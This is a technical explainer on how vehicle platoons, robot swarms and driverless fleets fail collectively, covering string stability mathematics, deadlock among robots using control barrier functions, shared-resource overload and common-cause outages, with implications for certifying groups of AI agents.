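# Collective failures in vehicle platoons and robot swarms, and what they imply for certifying groups of AI agents

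## How a group can fail when each member works as designed

A group of automated machines can become unsafe or stall even when each machine behaves as it was designed and tested to. Such collective failures arise from how the machines affect one another. For example, cars in a line amplify a small slowdown, robots that avoid collisions block each other's way, and driverless taxis all wait for the same few human helpers. This is a problem for certification, in which a regulator or independent body formally finds that a system meets stated safety requirements. A requirement that every machine meets individually may not determine how a hundred of them behave together. The same problem arises when many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) work side by side, but vehicles and robots have a longer record.

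### Platoons, swarms and driverless fleets

A platoon is a line of vehicles in one lane, each of which automatically controls its distance to the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver aid that holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, using only on-board sensors. Several cars that happen to follow one another with ACC switched on form a platoon without anyone organising it. Engineers usually express the gap as a time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. At 25 metres per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds means 37.5 metres. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that other vehicles send by radio. No car on the market offered such a radio connection when Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven ordinary models with ACC in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string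 stable?*

A robot swarm has no central controller. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby and on messages from its neighbours, and *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) treats this as the defining feature of the field. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes a simple design in which every robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its immediate neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its remaining neighbours are still in touch with the lost one, the robot turns round. This keeps the swarm together, although the program contains no instructions for the swarm as a whole. Swarms remain a laboratory subject, and *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024) reports that the technology had no commercial applications at that date.

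A driverless fleet is a number of vehicles without drivers that one company operates in the same city. The vehicles share software, servers, streets and staff, including remote assistants, who advise a vehicle when it requests help but do not drive it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how operators around the world rely on remote human help to varying degrees. These fleets are well past the experimental stage. Waymo (2026) reported tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission.

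### What "individually safe" means

A machine counts as individually safe here if it has passed examiners' tests, either alone or with one partner. Gunter and colleagues ran research tests of this kind. A lead car drove at 55 mph, slowed by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph for five seconds and then sped up again, while the car under test followed on ACC. Such a run shows whether the follower keeps its gap and how it brakes, but not how the tenth car in a line would behave.

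*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, sets out the conditions under which testing parts singly or in pairs is sound. The parts must operate independently and act the same on the test bench as in the whole system. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions among them, and it must be possible to examine their interactions two at a time and combine the results. Where these conditions do not hold, accidents can happen among components that have not failed and that meet their requirements.

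A small calculation shows how a test in pairs can mislead even where the conditions nearly hold. The amplification factor is the size of a follower's speed oscillation divided by that of the vehicle ahead, at a given frequency. Suppose that it is 1.1 for every car, so that each follower enlarges a speed change by 10 percent. If the lead car slows by 3 km/h, the car behind it slows by 3.3 km/h, a difference that hardly anyone would notice in a two-car test. The enlargements multiply, however, and after 20 followers the factor is

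1.1^20 ≈ 6.7

so the last car slows by about 20 km/h. Had each follower shrunk the change by 10 percent instead, the last car would slow by less than 0.4 km/h. On the test track the two designs differ by 0.6 km/h. Twenty cars back, one disturbance is some 55 times the size of the other.

Real cars can do worse than this. Gunter and colleagues put seven identical cars on ACC behind a lead car that slowed by 6 mph, and the last one slowed by 25 mph. On average, the slowdown therefore grew by about 23 percent from each car to the next.

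### Four routes to collective failure

In a platoon, a disturbance can grow along the line because each car responds slightly too strongly or too late to the one ahead and passes a larger disturbance to the one behind. This is the most tractable of the collective failures because influence runs mainly one way, so anyone who knows exactly how one car responds to another can predict much of how the line will behave. *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) summarizes the various definitions of string stability as requiring that disturbances do not grow along the platoon, whatever its length.

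Deadlock is a state in which agents wait for or block one another and none can proceed without outside help. A safety rule can itself cause deadlock. Many robots avoid collisions with a control barrier function, a formula that corrects a robot's commands as little as possible while keeping it out of unsafe states. Suppose two such robots have to swap places and meet head-on. Each robot's commands drive it toward its goal, while the correction holds it back. When the two effects balance, both robots stop permanently, even though they are undamaged and fully functional and either one alone would have driven straight to its goal. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, showed that robots under such controllers do stall in this kind of balance, at the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

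Machines can also fail together without coming near each other, by overloading a resource they share. A driverless car behaves sensibly when it requests human confirmation in a doubtful situation, but a hundred cars doing so within fifteen minutes create a queue. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than its staff could answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The cars also share the road, and Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. Smith doubted that this is easy for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

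The remaining route starts with a partial failure, a fault that disables one function of a robot while its other functions keep working and influencing other robots. This stretches the idea of a collective failure somewhat, since one member is broken, but the trouble comes from the other robots responding to it exactly as designed. Winfield and Nembrini examined how six kinds of fault would affect five group behaviours in their swarm. A robot that loses all power does the least harm, because the others steer round it. A robot that loses only its motors does the most, because it still signals and its neighbours still try to stay near it, which holds the swarm in place. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* reports trials in which a swarm of ten robots, two of them with dead motors, reached its target in only six runs out of ten.

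### Common-cause failure

Many machines can also stop at the same moment without affecting one another, because they all depend on one component, such as a server or a software version. Nuclear engineers have studied this kind of failure, called common-cause failure, for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* gives the example of two pressure relief valves that both failed to open because someone had set both to too high a pressure. Under its criteria, two or more components must fail or degrade close together in time from a single shared cause. The definition it follows excludes cases in which one component's failure causes another to fail, because analysts model those dependencies explicitly. Nuclear engineers therefore already use different tools for shared causes and for failures that spread between components.

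A clear recent example from the roads is the robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars of Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped in the middle of the street. Police called it a "system failure", and a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 vehicles were affected. An article on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), traced the stop to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which triggered each car's programmed response of halting where it was. If that account is right, each car would have stopped even if it had been the only one in Wuhan. Some doubt remains because Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

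Imagining one machine alone in the same conditions also helps to identify collective failures in other cases. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars halted a ferry system in Washington State. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and a ferry moves parked cars. Although no part was faulty, the failure was not collective, because a single rental car on an empty ferry would also have disabled itself. In San Francisco, a lone car at a dark traffic light would probably have received its answer promptly. The power cut was a cause common to all the cars, but the failure became collective because of the queue for answers.

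### Why each route needs its own test

The distinction matters in practice because a test that exposes one of these failures can miss the others. An examiner can expose a common-cause failure with a single vehicle by cutting its connection to the server or putting it on the ferry. Extra machines add nothing to that test, and spares of the same design give little protection because the same cause disables them too.

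Testing for amplification does not strictly require a long line of cars. Gunter and colleagues assessed all seven car models using two-car tests. They fitted a model of each car's response to the recorded speeds, then calculated whether disturbances would grow. An examiner needs to measure the ratio between the two cars' speed changes precisely enough to tell 1.1 from 0.9. Checking only whether the follower kept a safe distance would miss amplification. String stability also has a property that is useful to certifiers. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) stresses that the bounds on a disturbance do not depend on the length of the line, so vehicles can join or leave without upsetting stability.

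Deadlock has no such shortcut. Whether robots jam depends on how they and their goals are arranged, and Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, found that the complexity of the analysis rises roughly exponentially with the number of robots. Testing every arrangement of a large group is impractical. A certifier would need a proof, or else evidence that the robots can get out of a deadlock.

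To test for overload, an examiner needs to use a fleet of the real size and send requests in a burst, because the queue never forms if the same number of requests is spread evenly over a day. To test for partial failures, the examiner has to break one function at a time in a robot that belongs to a working group. Switching a robot off completely, the obvious test, produces the most harmless kind of failure, so a group that passes it may still be vulnerable to partial failures. Most earlier experiments also introduced faults suddenly, according to *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), whereas debris may build up on a motor over time. According to *Swarm Performance Indicators*, anyone who calls a swarm robust should state which kind of fault it tolerates and in how many robots.

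### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can cover a line of vehicles of any length, including lengths nobody could test, whereas a field test or simulation covers only one particular instance of a swarm's behaviour, as the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) observes. But a proof applies to a model, which may fit the real system badly. Gunter and colleagues' equations fit a hybrid car poorly because it braked much more readily than it accelerated, and in one test the predicted gap was off by 14 percent on average. With one set of failure rates, Winfield and Nembrini's reliability formula for swarms gave an ideal size of between three and four robots, fewer than the group behaviour needs, and they cautioned readers about the result.

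Experiments with real machines include the delays, noise and mechanical quirks that models leave out, and one clear failure is enough to refute a general claim that such groups are robust. But these experiments were small. The platoon test used eight vehicles, and the followers were all the same vehicle model, set to their shortest gap. Bjerknes and Winfield used ten robots. They estimated that a swarm of 40 would have a reliability of 0.5, but they acknowledge that this estimate extrapolates a formula beyond the ten robots.

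Researchers can simulate longer lines and larger groups cheaply, but the results can understate or overstate the danger. In Gunter and colleagues' simulation of the eight-vehicle test, the last car slowed from 50 to about 33 mph. On the road it fell below 25 mph, at which point its ACC switched off and the driver took over. Some of their other simulated platoons ended in collisions, but the model left out the emergency braking that real cars have, so real platoons might not have crashed.

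Only field records show what a fleet of hundreds does among the public. They offer no comparison, since nobody can rerun the same evening with half as many cars, and the operator usually holds the data. In its filing on the blackout, Waymo counted stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The company cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that without expert review of each stop it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary. For Wuhan, the operator has not published a count.

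## Theory: why small speed changes grow along a line of vehicles

A car on adaptive cruise control (ACC) is stable on its own if it returns to the right gap after a small disturbance when the car ahead drives at constant speed. Gunter and colleagues call this plant stability. In a common model of ACC without delays, any car that responds in the right direction to errors in gap and speed is plant stable. A line of such cars may still amplify disturbances, in which case it lacks string stability. For the same model, the exact range of string-stable settings can be derived algebraically.

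### What string stability requires

Engineers knew that disturbances could grow along a line of vehicles before they had a general definition of the problem. Swaroop and Hedrick (1996), in *String stability of interconnected systems*, supplied one that covers an unlimited chain of systems, each of which may respond nonlinearly. Let x_i stand for how far vehicle i is from steady driving, in gap and in speed. As *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* restates the definition, a line is string stable if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a starting limit δ > 0 such that, for every number of followers N,

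|x_i| < δ for all vehicles at the start ⟹ |x_i| < ε for all vehicles at all later times

String stability requires a single δ that works for every N. Suppose again that each car enlarges a speed change by 10 percent, and that no car in the line should deviate by more than 10 km/h. With 20 followers, the lead car may then deviate by 1.5 km/h, but with 50 followers, by only 0.09 km/h. In a line of any given length, the deviations eventually die out, so each line is stable in the ordinary sense. But no single δ works for all lengths, so the design is not string stable. *Network Systems and String Stability* (Stüdli, Seron and Middleton, 2017) distinguishes this fault from eventual instability, in which the deviations never die out once the line exceeds a certain length.

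The 1996 definition allows a disturbance to grow from one car to the next as long as the total stays bounded. Stricter versions forbid growth at any link. Definitions also differ in whether they measure a disturbance by its energy, which is the squared deviation added up over time, or by its peak, which is the largest deviation at any moment. Stüdli and colleagues reproduce an example with a mixed line in which a time parameter halves from each vehicle to the next. As the line gets longer, the peak rises, but the disturbance also dies away faster, so its energy stays bounded and the line is string stable when measured by energy but not by peak. Engineers now often define the property for a whole family of measures, called Lp string stability, where p = 2 means energy and p = ∞ means peak.

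The usual test looks at a disturbance's energy, because this can be checked one frequency at a time. If a follower's amplification factor is at most 1 at every frequency, no disturbance can gain energy as it passes through that car.

### From the cruise-control law to a condition

The standard model of ACC sets a car's acceleration by two errors:

acceleration = k1·(g − d − t·v) + k2·(u − v)

Here g is the gap, d the gap at standstill, t the time gap, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The first bracket is the gap error, the difference between the actual gap and the target gap set by the time gap at the current speed. The gain k1 sets how strongly the car corrects that error, and k2 sets how strongly it corrects a difference in speed.

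Let g, u and v now stand for small deviations from steady driving, so that the constant d drops out. For an oscillation at frequency ω (in radians per second, so that one cycle takes 2π/ω seconds), taking the rate of change amounts to multiplying by s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The gap changes at the rate u − v, and the law gives the acceleration:

s·g = u − v

s·v = k1·(g − t·v) + k2·(u − v)

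Eliminating g leaves the ratio of the follower's speed to the leader's, which engineers call the transfer function:

G(s) = v/u = (k2·s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + k1·t)·s + k1)

The amplification factor is the size of G at s = jω. Its square is

|G|² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k2 + k1·t)²·ω²)

This is at most 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

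ω²·(ω² + k1·(k1·t² + 2·k2·t − 2)) ≥ 0

At high frequencies the ω² inside the bracket dominates and the inequality holds for any car. Trouble can come only from slow oscillations, for which ω² is close to zero. The inequality holds at every frequency exactly when

k1·t² + 2·k2·t ≥ 2

Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026) state in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* that the same condition is necessary and sufficient when disturbances are measured by their energy. A longer time gap and higher gains both help to satisfy it, and cars that follow closely with low gains fail it.

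A follower can still overshoot when the condition is met. With t = 1 s, k1 = 2 and k2 = 0.1, values that Theodosis and colleagues use as an example for another purpose, the left side is 2.2, so a disturbance does not grow at any frequency and its energy does not increase. But if the lead car abruptly slows by 10 km/h and holds its new speed, the follower briefly slows by 10.3 km/h, which makes the peak of the disturbance 3 percent larger.

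### A worked example with a 2018 sedan

Gunter and colleagues fitted this law to recorded drives of production cars. For a full-size sedan at its closest following setting they obtained k1 = 0.052, k2 = 0.338 and t = 0.819 s. With these gains the car brakes at about 0.5 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres too short, and at about 0.7 m/s² when it is closing on the car ahead at 2 m/s. The condition gives

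0.052 × 0.819² + 2 × 0.338 × 0.819 ≈ 0.035 + 0.554 ≈ 0.59

which is far below 2. Every oscillation with a cycle longer than about 23 seconds grows. The worst has a cycle of about 40 seconds, and the amplification factor there is 1.13.

The real car also responds late. In the fitted model the measured gap and the leader's speed reach the controller with a delay τ of 0.948 s, while the car's own speed is up to date. The transfer function becomes

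G(s) = e^(−sτ)·(k2·s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + k1·t)·s + k1·e^(−sτ))

and its peak rises to 1.28, at a cycle of about 35 seconds. Over seven followers a sustained oscillation at the worst frequency grows 2.4 times without the delay and 5.6 times with it. On the road, seven of these sedans enlarged a single slowdown about fourfold. That is a plausible figure for a short event, which mixes many frequencies, most of which grow less than the worst one.

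Repeating the algebra with the delay, and using the facts that a cosine never exceeds 1 and that sin(ωτ) never exceeds ωτ, gives a condition that is again exact as long as the single car is stable:

k1·t·(t − 2τ) + 2·k2·(t − τ) ≥ 2

For the sedan, the left side is −0.13. Its delay is longer than its time gap, so both terms are negative whatever the gains k1 and k2, and retuning them could not make the car string-stable at this setting. This conclusion depends on the fitted delay, which is an estimate. The delay includes the time the car spends filtering noisy measurements, and Gunter and colleagues capped it at one second in the fit.

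Plant stability does not show whether small speed changes will grow along a line of vehicles. By the same equations, a single sedan would still settle behind a steady leader with a nine-second sensor delay.

The table below applies the formulas to two more sets of values from the same tests, one for the sedan at its longest setting and one for a mid-size SUV of another make at its closest.

| Car and setting | Time gap | k1·t² + 2·k2·t | Peak factor without delay | Peak factor with delay | Growth over seven followers, with delay |
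|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan, closest | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 5.6 times |
| Sedan, longest | 2.05 s | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 2.9 times |
| SUV, closest | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.44 | 1.71 | 42 times |

The longest setting more than doubles the sedan's time gap but hardly brings the car closer to meeting the condition, because the fitted gains are much weaker. The SUV's figure holds only for speed changes small enough to keep the last car within its normal range. If the lead car's speed varied by 1 km/h, the seventh follower's would vary by 42 km/h, but a 5 km/h variation would require larger speed changes than any car could make.

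### Why a fixed distance cannot work

Setting t = 0 in the law turns it into a rule for keeping a fixed distance. The left side of the condition is then zero for any gains, so the car must amplify some disturbances. The problem comes from keeping a fixed distance, not from this particular law, as a simple case shows. Suppose the car ahead slows from 25 to 20 m/s and the follower slows in exactly the same way one second later. The gap shrinks by 5 metres because of the delay. To restore the fixed distance, the follower must drive slower than 20 m/s for a while. The next car therefore faces a larger slowdown than the original one, and it too responds late.

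Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that no linear controller escapes this if it uses only the distance to the car ahead. They assume identical vehicles with identical controllers. Let H(s) describe how a vehicle's position responds to commands, and K(s) how the controller turns spacing errors into commands. An error then passes from one car to the next multiplied by

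T(s) = H(s)·K(s) / (1 + H(s)·K(s))

A command sets a vehicle's acceleration, and position follows from acceleration by adding up over time twice. Because of this double summation T equals 1 at zero frequency, which means that every car sooner or later copies a lasting change. It also means that any stable design obeys

∫₀^∞ ln|T(jω)| · dω/ω² ≥ 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies the car damps and positive at those it amplifies. No vehicle can follow very fast oscillations, so T shrinks toward zero at high frequencies and the logarithm is negative there. For the integral to be zero or more, the logarithm must be positive at other frequencies. A better controller can move the amplification to different frequencies or spread it thinly over many, but cannot remove it.

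In the paper's example, a slightly simplified model of a vehicle with a standard controller has a peak factor of 1.21, for oscillations with a period of just under seven seconds. In a simulation of six such cars 5 metres apart, with the leader accelerating to 20 m/s in 12 seconds, the spacing errors were largest at the back.

More on-board measurements do not necessarily help. According to *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018), the limit also applies to linear controllers that use the distances to a few vehicles ahead. Seiler and colleagues found that when cars also respond to the car behind, and weight both neighbours equally, the effect of disturbances on spacing still grows without bound as the line lengthens. Feedback from behind also complicates testing, because a test that disturbs only the leader can miss a failure. Stüdli and colleagues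 show a line with feedback in both directions where a disturbance to the first vehicle reaches the last without a growing peak, but a disturbance to the last vehicle affects the first more and more as the line gets longer.

### Longer time gaps and their price

The 2018 paper on one-way chains gives one way to avoid this growth, which is to let the controller use the car's own absolute speed. A time gap does this through the term t·v. In the example of the late follower, a car with a one-second time gap should be 5 metres closer at 20 m/s than at 25 m/s. The car moved 5 metres closer during the delay, exactly as the rule requires, so it has no lost distance to recover.

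*String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* describes the effect as smoothing. A car that kept its time gap perfectly would trace a smoothed copy of the leader's path, with an amplification factor of 1/√(1 + t²ω²), which is below 1 at every frequency above zero. At a time gap of one second, it would pass on about 85 percent of a ten-second oscillation. Without delay, the cruise-control law behaves exactly this way when k2 = 1/t. The time gap also changes the integral, which for this law is −(π/2)·(t − τ). A longer gap therefore allows more overall damping, while sensor delay reduces the amount available.

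Satisfying the condition takes more road space. With its fitted gains, the sedan would need a time gap of 2.48 s if there were no delay and 3.48 s with the delay included. At 25 m/s, a 3.48 s gap is 87 metres, compared with 20 metres at the closest setting. The standstill gap adds 8 metres in both cases. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 900 cars an hour at the 3.48 s gap, down from about 2,700 at the closest setting.

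Better equipment shortens the time gap needed to keep speed changes from growing. With a delay of 0.3 s and gains of k1 = 0.2 and k2 = 1, a gap of about 1.2 s is enough. But a car with k2 = 1 brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as it closes on another at 3 m/s, three times as hard as the sedan would, and passengers may find this uncomfortable.

Ordinary time gaps are also a problem for heavy trucks, because successive vehicles change speed at different places on the road. When the first truck slows on a steep hill, keeping the gap can require those behind to climb the same stretch faster than their engines allow. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* therefore proposes that each truck pass every point on the road at the same speed as the truck ahead, a fixed time later.

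### Radio data and its price

The alternative is cooperative adaptive cruise control. In an example from Seiler and colleagues, every car responds equally to the car ahead and to the leader's position, which it receives by radio. This halves the peak factor by which errors pass down the line, from 1.21 to 0.605, even though the cars still keep a fixed distance. They also warn that a car relying entirely on the leader would pass on no errors but would ignore the car directly in front, whose own disturbances are the most likely to cause a collision.

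Broadcasts from the leader are not essential. *Controller synthesis for string stability of vehicle platoons* derives string-stable controllers that use data from one or two vehicles ahead and finds the arrangement with two particularly effective. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, give a formula for the shortest time gap that such data permit:

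shortest time gap = 2·(lag + radio delay) / (2·r·ka + 1)

The lag is the time the engine and drivetrain take to respond, r is the number of vehicles ahead whose data the car receives, and ka is the gain on differences in acceleration. With a lag of 0.4 s, a radio delay of 0.1 s and ka = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 s for one vehicle ahead and 0.25 s for three. Adding vehicles does not help indefinitely, because one of the formula's conditions is that the lag must exceed 2·r·ka times the radio delay, and these values no longer meet it with four vehicles.

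Vehicles that share data by radio depend on a network. *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that lost data harm string stability and may lead to a collision. It proposes lengthening the time gap between vehicles as bursts of lost messages get longer, which takes up more road space when reception is poor. A design that needs the leader's data also requires somebody to designate the leader and establish the order of the cars, and vehicles that cannot see each other must identify one another reliably.

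*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) avoids those drawbacks by accepting some amplification. Its cars, which are meant to clear busy traffic lights quickly, hold fixed gaps of under 3 metres using radio data from only the car ahead. Each car also passes back a count of the vehicles in front of it. When the count exceeds a set maximum, the car switches to a time gap and starts a new platoon. Limiting the length this way is legitimate, since growth of 10 percent per car does little harm over five cars at low speed. But an inspector would have to approve the growth rate and maximum length together, because the harm depends on both.

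### Mixing different makes

Roads carry cars of many makes, and for cars that respond only to the one ahead this is less of a problem than it might seem. The first follower's speed change is the leader's multiplied by its own transfer function, the second follower's is that result multiplied by another, and so on:

(change at the last car) / (change at the leader) = G1·G2·…·GN

The amplification along a line of N cars is the product of the individual cars' amplification factors. If every car's factor is at most 1 at every frequency, the product is also at most 1, for any N and any order of cars. Manufacturers don't have to agree on gains or time gaps, or disclose them to each other, so a regulator could impose the limit one car model at a time.

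The same multiplication shows that cars that damp speed changes can compensate for cars that amplify them. The sedan amplifies speed changes with a 35-second cycle by a factor of 1.28. Three followers that each have a factor of 0.9 at that frequency bring the total down to 0.93, while two leave it slightly above 1. A limit on only the average amplification would still be risky, because nothing controls the order of cars in traffic and several amplifying cars could drive in a row.

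This simple multiplication fails when a car also responds to vehicles further ahead, because disturbances then reach it by several paths and add up. Dutta and colleagues therefore require a car that receives data from r vehicles to respond to each with a factor of at most 1/r. Testing such a car with only one other car would miss most of the paths.

With a factor of exactly 1, disturbances that start in the middle of the line, such as a gust of wind or a slope, can also add up. If each of 20 cars adds a deviation of 1 km/h and none of it fades, the last car may deviate by 20 km/h. With factors of 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10 km/h, however long the line. The main theorem in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* therefore requires a gain strictly below 1. Under that condition, it covers disturbances on every vehicle and vehicles that respond nonlinearly.

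Unlike that theorem, most of the results above assume linear responses, which real cars have only for small changes. A car that brakes more readily than it accelerates has no single amplification factor. Once a car reaches the limit of its brakes or engine, its response no longer grows in proportion to the disturbance. Measured delays may also vary from moment to moment, and lost radio messages are not equivalent to a fixed delay. The condition k1·t² + 2·k2·t ≥ 2 is therefore most useful for rejecting designs, because a car that fails it will amplify ordinary small disturbances, but a car that passes may still respond badly in an emergency.

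### String stability does not prevent collisions

Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower can manage only 5 m/s². The front car stops in 39 metres and the follower needs 62.5, so they collide even if the follower reacts instantly, however little it amplifies small disturbances. Cars can also amplify every slowdown without colliding, as the seven sedans did. Certifiers therefore need evidence both that a design prevents collisions and that it does not amplify slowdowns, but until recently few designs came with a proof of both.

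Theodosis and colleagues found that, for the ordinary cruise-control law, one condition guarantees both safety and string stability. If k2·t is at least 1, there is a set of safe starting states, with adequate gaps for the speeds, from which the cars never collide or roll backwards whatever the leader does, and the line is string stable by both the energy and peak measures. The sedan at its closest setting has k2·t = 0.28 and would need a time gap of nearly 3 seconds to meet this condition. A line can be string stable by the energy measure without meeting it, as in the example with t = 1 s, k1 = 2 and k2 = 0.1, where k2·t is only 0.1.

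The guarantee covers only lines that start in the safe set, and the plain law can demand accelerations or speeds that are unacceptable on a public road. Theodosis and colleagues therefore propose a nonlinear version. It keeps the speed-matching term with k2 = 1/t and replaces the gap correction with one that flattens out for large errors and fades as the car nears the speed limit. They prove that cars with this controller stay apart, respect the speed limit and do not amplify disturbances under any of the Lp measures, even if each car has different settings. The basic proof assumes that a car delivers the commanded acceleration at once. Their extension to cars with a drivetrain lag needs the acceleration of the car ahead, so it requires radio again.

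*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) presents a controller that accounts for braking limits directly and uses only on-board measurements of distance and speed. The controller adds a margin to the normal gap for the extra distance that a faster follower needs to stop. It calculates this margin from the weakest braking that any vehicle in the platoon can guarantee on the steepest slope. If that is 5 m/s², for example, a follower at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s keeps up to 22.5 metres of extra distance. When a vehicle lacks the power to keep up, the controller temporarily allows a larger gap. Unlike designs based on control barrier functions, it does not need to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving.

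Trakas and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions on the vehicles and their starting positions, no cars collide, no command exceeds what the brakes or engine can deliver, and each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds of the car ahead, apart from a fixed offset. The proof assumes instantaneous measurements, a condition the sedan, with its delay of nearly a second, would not satisfy. The guarantee is also weaker than strict string stability, because the offsets can add up from car to car, so the bound between neighbouring cars does not by itself rule out a deviation from the leader's speed that grows steadily toward the back. In simulations with up to 100 followers, the deviation did not grow this way, and in the larger platoons its maximum hardly changed with length.

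## Theory: why robots that avoid collisions can block one another

Cars in a line respond mainly to what is ahead of them. Two robots that meet on an open floor respond to each other, and the rule that keeps them from colliding can stop both permanently. With control barrier functions, a few lines of algebra are enough to prove that two robots never collide and that they sometimes never reach their destinations.

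### The smallest safe correction

Grover and colleagues study a simple version of the method, for robots that can move in any direction and change speed instantly. Each robot continually repeats three steps. It first computes a desired velocity, which points straight at its goal and is proportional to the remaining distance:

desired velocity = k·(goal − position)

It then works out which velocities are safe. Let D be the distance between two robots and S the smallest distance permitted. The barrier function is

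h = D² − S²

which is positive when the robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. The safety constraint is

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never drops below zero. The two robots share the constraint equally, which gives each a speed limit in the direction of the other:

speed toward the other robot ≤ γ·(D² − S²) / (4·D)

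Finally, the robot picks the velocity closest to its desired one among those that respect this limit for every other robot. Because each robot makes only half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision, the safety proof assumes that the others follow the same rule.

### Two robots meeting head-on

Suppose two robots start 10 metres apart and have to swap places, with S = 1 m, k = 0.2 per second and γ = 1 per second. The speed limit is higher than their desired speed until they are 6.9 metres apart, and then it starts to slow them.

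| Distance apart | Desired speed | Speed limit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s | none |
| 5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.1 m/s | 0 | 1.1 m/s |

Ten seconds after the limit takes effect, the robots are about a millimetre short of the minimum distance and have practically stopped. Each is still 5.5 metres from its goal. Its controller still computes a desired speed of 1.1 m/s, but the correction cancels it.

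The constraint limits only the speed toward the other robot, so either robot could safely move sideways. But the desired velocity points straight ahead, and the smallest correction never adds sideways motion because that would make the correction larger than necessary.

Grover and colleagues prove that this happens for any positive values of k, even if the robots' values differ, provided that the robots and goals lie on one line and each goal is beyond the other robot's starting point. A robot with a stronger pull toward its goal may reach its speed limit earlier, but both robots still stop.

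### A balance of forces

The same analysis shows that every deadlock under this method is such a balance, for any number of robots. Each neighbour at exactly the minimum distance pushes a robot back like a spring, and robots further away do not push. A deadlocked robot therefore always has at least one neighbour at the minimum distance. This is why deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, where continuing toward the goals would violate the constraint. Grover and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their earlier paper for robots with limited acceleration, so the problem does not come from assuming that robots can change speed instantly.

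Two robots rarely get stuck this way in practice. Their deadlocked positions form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of being one of them. The deadlock is also unstable. If the robots in the example meet with a sideways offset of one millimetre, their desired velocities gain a small sideways component that increases the offset. The offset doubles about three times a second, and after roughly four seconds the robots are side by side and passing each other.

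Grover and colleagues prove that three identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the opposite side, close in on the centre and stop with every pair at the minimum distance. With three robots, a small offset does not prevent this. Each robot has two neighbours in front of it, in directions 60 degrees apart, and the smallest correction that avoids a collision cancels its whole command whenever its goal lies between them. Turning the group by a few degrees leaves every goal within that range.

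Tests with Khepera robots, small wheeled laboratory machines, are consistent with this theory. With two robots, sensor noise made the exact alignment hard to achieve, so the researchers had to start the test as if the robots were already deadlocked. Three robots deadlocked on their own, and someone had to free them by hand.

Larger groups are harder to analyse because there are more ways for robots to hold one another in place. Counting which robots stand at the minimum distance from which others, there is one possible pattern for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. For N robots, with N at least 3, the paper gives a lower bound of

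(N + 1)·(N − 1)! / 2

which comes to almost two million for ten robots. Its authors left groups of four or more to future work.

### Never colliding and eventually arriving

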